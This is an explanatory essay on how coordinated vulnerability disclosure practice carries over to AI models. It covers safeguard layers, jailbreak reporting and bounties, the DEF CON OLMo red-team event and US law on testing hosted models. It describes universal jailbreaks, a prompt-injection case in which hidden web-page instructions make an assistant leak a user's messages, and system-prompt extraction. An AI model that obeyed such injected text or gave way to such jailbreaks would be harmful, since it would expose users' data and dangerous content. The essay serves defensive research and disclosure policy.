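# Responsible disclosure and the role of AI companies in authorising security research on their models

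## What is responsible disclosure, and what is there to disclose about an AI model?

Responsible disclosure, which many practitioners prefer to call coordinated disclosure, means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. The practice developed for ordinary software, where a security flaw lets an attacker do something the system's owner meant to forbid, such as reading another person's files. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but outsiders keep finding ways around the refusals, so researchers who test these models now face the same choice about whom to tell and when.

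Keeping a flaw secret gives the maker time to repair it, but in the meantime the people exposed to it cannot protect themselves, and the maker has less reason to hurry. Most of the rules below are meant to settle how much time the maker should get and what happens when that time runs out.

### One case from discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that has mediated between finders and software makers since 1988, sets out the usual division of labour in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). A finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against other work and prepares a fix. Deployers, the people who run the product, have to install that fix. Sometimes a coordinator helps the parties deal with one another. Two flaws in PHP,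 which website owners rushed to patch in October 2026, went through all of these stages, and problems at some of them show how disclosure can fail.

PHP is a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its core developers noticed a mistake in how it manages memory. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), someone sketched a possible attack at the time, but nobody found a concrete way to exploit the mistake, and clearer problems took priority. The security team also could not agree on a fix. One proposal broke compatibility with existing programs, another gave attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's lack of resources and its way of making decisions,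 which was by consensus, according to the Foundation's statement in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

In August 2026, the security firm Calif turned the theoretical problem into a working attack. It was auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*). Calif reported the problem privately, emailing Volker Dusch, a security engineer working with the Foundation, to ask for an urgent meeting. It showed a small exploit (a program that uses a flaw) running in a test environment, as Dusch recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Once the PHP security team had seen the exploit, everyone agreed the problem was real. OpenAI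 and another security firm, Wiz, then reported further routes to the same root cause.

Besides writing the patch, the PHP team had to get it to users. The project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from a Linux distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, or in a ready-made image from Docker Hub. Those distributors needed the patch early so that they could have updates ready on release day. The team also helped coordinate fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz reached large cloud hosts where the team had no contacts, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update. All this took place under an embargo, the agreed period in which a reported flaw stays private. Every helper could leak the flaw, and CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as an embargo lengthens and more parties join.

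On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked and began circulating on forums and social media, with no technical details and the wrong severity score. The Foundation moved the release forward to 21 October but no earlier, because distributors were still packaging the fix. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, then deleted it after copies had spread. Chainguard, a company that supplies software images, released patched versions more than six hours before the agreed time. An attacker can compare patched code with the old code to work out what was wrong, and Dusch complained that anyone can now do this much faster than before.

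Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks already under way justified releasing the patch early. CERT/CC does treat evidence of exploitation as a strong reason to speed up publication, but the evidence in this case is disputed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported attempts from 17 October, four days before the fix. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, judged that the reports Lorenc relied on did not hold up, and Dusch found that several exploit screenshots on social media came from attacks that worked only on a specially modified copy. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, they were a reason to move the date for everybody, because a distributor that releases a patch before the others protects its own customers but reveals the patch to whoever is attacking everyone else.

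The official release followed on 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the expected wave of mass hacks had mostly not happened. The preparation probably helped, although we can't know what would have happened without it.

Attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its makers shipped an emergency patch in July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Attacks this fast explain the order of steps in the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026): maintainers release the fixed version, publish the advisory (the notice that describes the flaw), announce it widely, and then credit the reporter.

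### How the practice arose

In the early 1990s finders and vendors had no such routine. The US government had funded CERT/CC after what O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* describes as the first major virus outbreak on the internet, and the centre issued public warnings about flaws. It could remove details from a report before publishing a warning, and the warnings were often vague.

Some finders responded by publishing everything. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security flaws, which became a centre of what its supporters called full disclosure. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, its members argued that attackers already knew many of these methods, so administrators deserved to know them too and could then check their own systems. They also argued that publicity would shame vendors into acting. Opponents replied that the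 list armed attackers and that forcing a vendor's hand amounted to extortion. In an undated article written after full disclosure had taken hold, a contributor to USENIX, an association for computing professionals, complained that advisories, including CERT's, were often too vague to let administrators fix the problem themselves. The contributor blamed vendors for the turn to publicity, calling open communication between them and finders "more of a myth than anything".

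Microsoft became the main target of the hackers' campaign. In March 1997 the developer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, the company's business operating system. Most of the security community considered this a flaw, but Microsoft insisted that it wasn't and that customers should guard their administrator accounts. Five years later, after many public embarrassments, Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft began hiring its former critics. Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers with much of that change. They rely partly on interviews with the hackers, who had an interest in that account, but the sequence of events is consistent with it. People were also taken to court over security research during this history, and researchers still face some risk of legal action.

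In October 2000, CERT/CC tried to settle the dispute by adopting a policy of publishing every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). It would warn the vendor beforehand, credit the reporter, and publish the vendor's side even where the two disagreed. Active attacks could shorten the period, and a flaw that required changes to a technical standard could lengthen it. CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits because it judged that far more people suffer from their misuse than benefit from them. It answered those who wanted flaws kept secret until a fix existed by arguing that finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have no choice but to go public to coerce the vendor.

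A coordinator is most useful when no single vendor can fix the problem. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found weaknesses in WPA2, the protocol that protects Wi-Fi traffic, that affected almost every device that implemented it correctly. Bekker (2017) reports that Vanhoef began notifying vendors in mid-July and meant to publish in August, but delayed and brought in industry organisations once the scale became clear. CERT/CC privately notified a broad group of vendors in late August. When the details came out in October, its public note listed 15 affected vendors, including Cisco and Intel. The OpenBSD operating system project had quietly released its fix weeks earlier with Vanhoef's permission. He later called giving that permission a bad decision, because others could have rediscovered the flaw by studying the patch.

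Two international standards now describe the routine. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and informs the public, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor investigates and repairs a flaw internally. Many companies also run a disclosure programme, which provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws but does not pay for reports. A bug bounty adds a reward for valid reports. Goerzen and Coleman trace the early experiments with bounties partly to the pressure of full disclosure, which pushed companies to find flaws before others published them on a mailing list. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few intermediaries, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, now organise much of this trade by connecting independent researchers with client companies, and earn their money from that intermediary position.

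### Why "responsible" fell out of favour

The older term, "responsible disclosure", favoured vendors. As they generally used it, it meant telling only the vendor about a flaw until the vendor issued a patch, however long that took. The term implied that a researcher who lost patience and published was irresponsible, but it implied no similar criticism of a company that failed to act on a report.

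In 2010 a Google researcher published details of a Windows flaw after failing to agree a timetable with Microsoft, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft announces coordinated plan for bug reporting*. That July Microsoft dropped the term "responsible disclosure", saying in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that endless debate was getting in the way of protecting customers. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, explained in the company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that "responsible" is subjective and that even the drafters of the ISO standard had removed the word from its title.

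Moussouris conceded that the new policy was based on the old one. Its one substantive addition was that if attacks began before a patch was ready, the finder and vendor could publish together, with advice on how users might protect themselves in the meantime. Many independent observers can see attacks, so the trigger does not depend on the vendor's opinion of its own progress. CERT/CC also prefers "coordinated", explaining in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that "responsible" shifts attention from the problem to who is good and who is bad. It otherwise treats the two terms as synonyms.

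### What protects a hosted AI model

Most people use the strongest AI models as a hosted service, sending requests to a model that runs on the company's computers and receiving its answers. A model trained on an enormous amount of text may have learned dangerous information as well as useful information, so companies add safeguards, usually in several layers.

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the model has learned from general text, the company trains it further on examples of harmful and harmless requests, rewarding it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than a fixed rule, so it may still answer one phrased unlike anything in its training.

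A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and blocks what it identifies as dangerous. It can stop a harmful answer even when the main model doesn't refuse. The company chooses how strict to make it, and a stricter setting prevents more harm but also blocks more legitimate questions from chemists and security engineers.

Account monitoring tracks behaviour over time. Someone planning an attack may split the work into questions that each seem innocent, but the company can look for the pattern across many conversations, then restrict or ban the account. Often, the model has answered by the time the company acts. The company also has trouble telling a researcher testing the safeguards from a criminal trying to get past them, because the two may type much the same things.

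All these layers are on the company's own servers, so it can change them for every user at once, without having to organise a chain of distributors as PHP's maintainers did. A company that has released an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, cannot change the copies people already have.

### What outsiders find

Some findings are ordinary security holes in the product around the model. An AI service has logins, databases and stored conversations like any other online business. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives as typical examples stealing company data, getting into other users' accounts and defeating the login check. The disclosure process for software was built for flaws like these, and company disclosure programmes concentrate on them.

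Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The attacker sends requests to the service much as any customer would, without breaking into a computer. A narrow jailbreak may open up only a single subject, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which is why safety researchers worry about universal ones most. One of the two authors took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. Neither author is neutral, since both want companies to do more about such reports and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of the large developers. Narrow jailbreaks can also matter a great deal. The two authors say that an alleged one concerning cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's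 Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026.

Other harmful behaviour needs no attacker. A model may give bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis, or produce sexual images of a real person without their consent. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* uses the word "flaw" for these problems as well as security holes, and calls for companies to accept reports on all of them. It notes that developers who include AI systems in their bug bounties often limit those bounties to security problems.

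Some flaws are hard to classify. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an AI assistant that reads the page obeys them and sends its user's private messages to a stranger. This is a data breach caused by how the model responds to text. How the flaw is classified can affect the legal protection of the person who reports it. HackerOne, for instance, offers companies two separate promises not to take legal action against good-faith research, which is testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. One covers traditional systems and the other covers the behaviour of AI models, and a company may adopt either one alone.

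Someone has to decide who may test a system, who is told of the result, and what gets published. With PHP the first decision hardly arose, because the source code is public and anyone can examine a copy on their own machine. The project, the finders and the distributors settled the other two among themselves, imperfectly. With a hosted model, the company has a large say in all three. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful outputs, that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that the bounties for the most dangerous kinds bind participants to secrecy. Many finders who have not agreed to secrecy still post their jailbreaks on social media.

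## Do the rules for software flaws fit flaws in AI models?

Once the PHP security team had seen Calif's exploit, nobody disputed that the flaw was real, that the PHP project had to fix it, or that the patch would protect any site that installed it. Each of these points can be in doubt when someone reports a jailbreak. But the comparison tends to understate the problems with software, where exploits and patches sometimes fail and a single flaw can affect dozens of companies. A difference between the two fields matters for disclosure only where software practice has no way to handle it.

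### Proving that the flaw is real

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and give a dangerous answer to the same prompt on the next. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that, because of this, the Google staff who check reports may be unable to reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. When an attempt fails, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred tries. Closely related models also respond differently, and a change in training can make a problem disappear and later return.

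Models give some unsafe answers even when nobody is attacking them. In tests for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. Because some answers are unsafe without a jailbreak, one unsafe answer doesn't show that a jailbreak works. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. They add that some outputs are unacceptable even once.

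Software exploits can be unreliable too. *Aftershock* (2026) tested 17 working exploits of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, running each one ten times. Only seven succeeded every time. But an exploit that works half the time still leads an engineer to a mistake in the code that is there on every run. Nobody can point to a faulty line in a language model, so the success rate is most of the evidence. A useful report therefore has to include the number of attempts, the model version and the settings.

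That is more work for both sides, but it seems manageable. Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of accepting them. About one in six led the company to change something, about the same rate as in its wider reward programme. Jailbreaks were out of scope, so the figure is only indirect evidence about them, but the reports Google accepted concerned the same unpredictable kind of system.

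### Agreeing on what the model should have done

The main international catalogue of software vulnerabilities defines one as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that invents a court case, or a hiring model that favours one group of applicants, doesn't fit that definition well. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the wider term "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Intent is what the model is for, and scope is its limits, including known problems that its maker doesn't plan to fix. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. For example, if a company releases a raw model as a building block and warns that it has no protections, it isn't a flaw when the model answers a dangerous question.

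They use this definition as the basis for a process they call coordinated flaw disclosure. The maker first publishes an extended model card, a document setting out the intent and scope of the whole system, including its filters, with measurable claims where possible. A card for a malware detector might state how often the detector wrongly flags a harmless file. A finder then submits example inputs and outputs and argues that they violate the card. The maker checks that the examples support the report, decides whether the behaviour breaches the card, and may reject the report if the examples look unrepresentative.

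A finder whose report the maker rejects could appeal to an independent panel. In software, a finder whose report is rejected can publish it, and other people can usually check the claim. With a hosted model, the maker may be the only party able to verify the claim, and outsiders will struggle to tell real evidence of bias from a few selected examples. The panel could examine confidential company data without passing it to the finder. Once the maker or the panel accepts a flaw, an automated system would keep the examples and rerun them periodically, in case the flaw returns in a later version of the model.

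A weakness of this scheme is that companies write their own cards, so they can reduce the number of reportable flaws by promising little or by listing jailbreaks as a known limitation. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it becomes widespread enough, even if the company never planned for it. The clause helps only if companies agree to let someone else enforce it.

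Hackers tried out much of the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a security conference, on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes two of the scheme's designers, reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 in total. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, most often because they gave a single example of a known failure instead of showing a systematic one. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic evidence. By that evening they had stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks, because people could mass-produce them. One security engineer, frustrated by the changing rules, kept talking to the judges, learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350. People used to software bugs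 can evidently learn to supply statistical proof, although this engineer could talk to the judges in person for two days.

The judges also had to decide whether an answer was harmful, which could depend on why the user wanted it or on the laws and customs of the user's country. In one case, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the model card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice, but the model behaved as before. The change warned careful users, but editing the manual would rarely be accepted as a fix for a software bug.

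The trial gave little evidence about the independent panel, the most ambitious part of the scheme. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, with volunteers to help participants argue their case. The organisers had also filled OLMo's card with unachievable claims to give the hackers something to attack. No company would write such a card for a commercial product, and nobody yet knows whether a company would let outsiders overrule it.

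### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed

Google excluded jailbreaks from the dedicated reward programme for AI flaws that it launched in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asked users to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products instead. Its stated reason, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, was that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

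Brown and Jaycox had given more specific reasons the year before. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so blocking them all may be impossible.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim about long-term effort, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, support their argument. The team tested six published jailbreak techniques on three language models, each with a classifier checking incoming requests. In the most effective defence, they gave another model one successful example of each technique and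 had it write about a thousand imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They then trained the classifier on the imitations, along with ordinary harmless requests so that it wouldn't learn to block everything.

Successful attacks fell by 99.6% for the same techniques and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The imitations accounted for much of the gain. About 12% of attacks still succeeded when the team trained the classifier on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when the team used the full set.

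A company can therefore do something useful about a particular report without first solving the general problem. The results are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the altered versions themselves. They warn that someone who knew how the defence worked might design an attack around it. They also say that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause great damage, because some attacks must succeed before the defence can learn from them.

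Google is right that no list of blocked jailbreaks will ever be complete and that the work crosses disciplines. The judges at DEF CON, for example, needed legal experts and sometimes had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. But neither point is a good reason to turn reports away. The company can ask for a longer embargo if a repair takes a long time. If its classifiers learn from examples, it needs people to send them, and Peng and colleagues themselves recommend responsible disclosure and bug bounties for this purpose.

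Software makers also face repeated bypasses. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) follows a series of attacks on n8n, a task-automation tool that tries to stop users' code from doing forbidden things. The company acknowledged every report within two days, and each patch closed the reported bypass. Researchers then found another, because the patches relied on a list of what to forbid and the company could not anticipate everything that belonged on it. A jailbreak classifier has a similar weakness. n8n kept accepting reports, and each round of fixes was more thorough than the last.

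### How fast fixes arrive, and whether they last

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that the public can't see how quickly they act. They propose an independent organisation that would handle reports and publish how long fixes take for each model. Without such figures, the evidence comes from individual cases. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI made several updates in response, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

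Software flaws often take longer to fix than one might expect. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days from disclosure to the first fixed release in the Apache project's libraries, which many companies build into their own products. Users then have to receive the fix. *Aftershock* found a median of 181 days between a repair to the Linux kernel and its arrival on Google's Pixel phones, based on only eight cases. A company that hosts its own model can avoid this second delay. Attackers also have less to work with, because they can't download the old and new versions of the model and compare them, as they could with PHP.

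Software fixes often fail as well. *X.js* (2026) tested packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, and found 94 advisories whose demonstration attack still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of those advisories may have named the wrong version, but the newest releases of two packages, each downloaded hundreds of thousands of times a week, were still vulnerable. Most incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel went unnoticed for 50 to 200 days, according to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025).

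Researchers could count these failures because anyone can obtain both versions of the software and run the attack again. Users of a hosted model generally can't see which version they are using, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and they can't reproduce the original problem once the company has changed the model. If a jailbreak stops working, the company may have blocked it, or it may just have failed by chance.

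A fix may also cover less than it appears to. The MLCommons researchers expect developers to train models to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks, and may in future test separately whether a model is responding to the disguise or to the dangerous request inside it. A model that recognises only the disguise will refuse the reported prompt but may still answer the same request in a new disguise. Testers therefore need to try new variants as well as the original prompt to find out whether a fix has worked.

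### One jailbreak, several companies

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned of two jailbreak techniques that worked on many companies' services. CyberMaterial reported that one affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and the other affected seven of those eight. Companies train their models on similar text and towards similar behaviour, which probably explains much of the overlap. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, classes universal jailbreaks of the leading models as coordination problems rather than bugs belonging to one vendor.

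The Wi-Fi flaws of 2017 are a precedent from software, but in that case a shared technical standard determined who had the problem and what counted as a correct repair. AI companies have no such standard for what a model should refuse. Each company has to test its own model, decide whether the answers break its own rules, and train its own defences. Two companies may reasonably disagree about whether the same output is a problem.

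Coordination is easier in one respect, because each AI company can repair its own service as soon as it is ready. A change to a hosted model reveals far less about the flaw than OpenBSD's early Wi-Fi patch did. The companies mainly need to agree on when the finder may publish, since a description published after the first company's fix may still help people attack the others.

Even within one product, it may be unclear who should fix a flaw. At DEF CON, the judges discovered that OLMo's separate safety filter was set up more leniently than expected. When it detected a dangerous request, it prompted OLMo to try again with instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. That made jailbreaks easier, and fixing the problem meant changing how the organisers had connected the two models. A business that builds an app on another company's model can create the same kind of problem without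 either company noticing.

### Which rules to keep

The basic terms of coordinated disclosure carry over well to hosted models. Cattell and colleagues recount that researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI, then waited the 90 days customary in software before publishing. Google applies its ordinary disclosure policy, which Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence", to the AI bugs it accepts. Specialists at AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre think programmes modelled on software disclosure can help with safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advise companies to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting the reports could be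 costly.

The rules for proof and repair need to change. A company should judge a jailbreak by how often it works against a stated version of the model, and should group reports by technique so that it doesn't pay for the same idea repeatedly. It should also keep testing after the repair, because retraining can undo it. Software engineers also routinely rerun old tests on new versions, but an AI company can't be as confident as they are when it marks a flaw as closed.

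The rules for software flaws fail for open-weight models because even a long embargo does not let the maker repair a copy on an attacker's own computer. Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use for years, but the people running them are usually the ones in danger, so they have a reason to install the patch. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has a reason to keep the vulnerable copy, or to remove the safeguards by training it further. Some of these models are also capable. *Policy Pulse* reports that US government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Telling the maker privately can still improve its next release, and a school or hospital running the current one can add a filter if someone warns it.

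## Why do researchers need a company's permission to test its model?

Researchers need a company's permission to test a model it hosts mainly because every prompt goes through an account that the company can close. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it on their own machine, where nobody can cut off their access. Many who test hosted models also worry that the company will sue them or that prosecutors will treat the test as hacking. The law on both points is unsettled, but in the United States an ordinary jailbreak test is probably less risky than many researchers fear.

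### Breaking the terms of service

Users accept a company's terms of service and usage policy when they open an account. These rules usually ban seeking harmful content, and a jailbreak test almost has to break that ban, because a harmful answer is the evidence that a safeguard failed.

Breaking these terms is not in itself a crime. The company could sue for breach of contract, but it would usually have to prove a loss to recover much money, and a few bad answers in a private chat rarely cause one. Suspending the account is cheaper and doesn't require going to court. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, warned that companies can ban a person's email address, IP address and credit card, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). A ban also stops any other research the person was doing through the account.

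The artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that Midjourney's image generator would produce close copies of scenes and characters from well-known films. After Southen first made results public, Midjourney banned him twice. It also changed its terms to forbid users to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property rights, and threatened offenders with a permanent ban or legal action. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding the subscription fees.

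This account comes from Southen and Marcus, so Midjourney may have seen the matter differently. Whatever the company's motive, the new term is a problem for researchers, because the only way to find out whether an image generator copies films is to try to make it copy one. A suspension may also do little to stop someone determined. Southen completed the work, although he had to pay for new accounts and break the rules again.

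### When a test counts as hacking

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Breaking into a company's server is access without authorisation. A person exceeds authorised access when they are allowed to use a computer but use it to get information they are not entitled to. Prosecutors and companies sometimes argued that breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the Act, which would have made much model testing a federal crime.

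The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer in Georgia had used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database and his reason for using it didn't matter. It treated access as either allowed or not allowed, but declined in a footnote to decide whether only a technical barrier can deny access or whether a contract can too.

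A customer who types a jailbreak into a chat box is using a part of the service open to customers, and receives text the model wrote in reply. Under the reasoning in *Van Buren*, this access seems to be authorised. The legal risk is greater if the test extracts something the company meant to keep from all outsiders, such as another customer's conversations.

The legal risk is also greater once the company has told the researcher to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Power Ventures had kept using Facebook after receiving a letter ordering it to stop, and had got around a technical block to do so. The court held that this later access was unauthorised. A researcher who opens a new account after an explicit ban may therefore be taking a larger legal risk than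 one who breaks the usage policy on a first account.

In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy covers a person who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, does so in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make that class of product or its users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. The department also said it would not bring charges merely because someone had broken the terms of a web service open to the public.

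The policy governs only the Justice Department's lawyers. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, a later administration can withdraw it, and states have their own hacking laws. The policy also does not affect private lawsuits. Congress gave victims of a violation the right to sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year, and the department cannot take that right away. A company can count the cost of investigating an incident towards the $5,000, so it might reach that figure even if the test damaged nothing.

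The policy's wording also fits some tests of AI models better than others. A prompt that makes an assistant leak private messages exposes a security flaw, but a prompt showing that a model gives worse advice to women may not. HackerOne (2024) cited *Sandvig v. Barr* when it asked for legal protection for the second kind of research. The researchers in that case wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade, and they sued the government in 2016 because they feared prosecution. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking the sites' terms would not violate the Act. The ruling reassured researchers, but it took almost four years to get, and other judges do not have to follow it.

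### The law against breaking digital locks

Besides hacking law, which covers access to computers, the US has a law that covers access to copyrighted works, including software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls this access, for example by breaking the encryption on a film disc. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If every jailbreak prompt counted as an act of circumvention, a researcher whose automated test sent thousands of prompts could owe millions of dollars.

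Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or systems whose owner or operator has agreed to the test. It therefore offers little to someone testing a hosted model without permission. It also covers only security flaws.

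In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academics supported the petition and asked that the exemption also cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. An association of app developers, a coalition of copyright owners' groups and the bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the petition. They argued that it was too broad, that Congress should decide the matter, and that contracts were the real obstacle for researchers. The copyright owners' representative said at the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

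The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports that the Librarian refused the exemption on the recommendation of the Register, Shira Perlmutter. Perlmutter considered the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but she recommended refusal because the supporters had not shown that Section 1201 was what prevented it. The rules allow an exemption only when "the preponderance of the evidence" supports one (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

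Perlmutter examined each barrier that researchers said they faced:

- **Accounts.** A password is a typical digital lock, and stealing or cracking one could break the law. But most lower courts have held that someone who enters a valid password has not circumvented anything, even if they had no right to use it. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban therefore probably stays outside Section 1201.
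- **Rate limits.** Many services reject requests that arrive too quickly. Researchers deal with this by waiting longer between requests, which complies with the limit. OpenAI's own documentation teaches customers how to do it. Some researchers also switch internet addresses, but Perlmutter doubted that a limit which leaves the service open to everyone controls access to a copyrighted work.
- **Safeguards.** The statute describes a lock as something that requires a person to supply information, or apply some process, to get in. A filter or a model's refusal training requires nothing of the kind, and a nearly endless variety of ordinary prompts will pass. The system also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt. The user has defeated the purpose of the safeguard without disabling it.

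The weaknesses that make language models hard to secure also make their safeguards poor candidates for legal protection as locks, because a barrier that depends on interpreting language has no definite key. A company that wants Section 1201 protection would do better to put a dangerous capability behind a separate login than to train the model to refuse.

Another problem was that the supporters' own draft covered only tests that the system's owner or operator had authorised, while researchers needed protection for tests the company refused to authorise. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the government agency that advises the Register in these proceedings, proposed dropping that condition. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about allowing people to get around controls on servers they had no right to use, partly because running large numbers of AI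 requests costs the company money.

NTIA agreed that opening new accounts and avoiding rate limits were probably lawful under Section 1201, but disagreed about some jailbreaks. Companies often give a model hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract this text would count as circumvention. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because the text might itself be a copyrighted work and the model's refusal does keep the user from seeing it. But the argument is harder to apply to most jailbreak studies, which look for harmful answers that did not exist until the model wrote them.

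NTIA also suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover biased or infringing outputs, arguing that these are security flaws too. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption.

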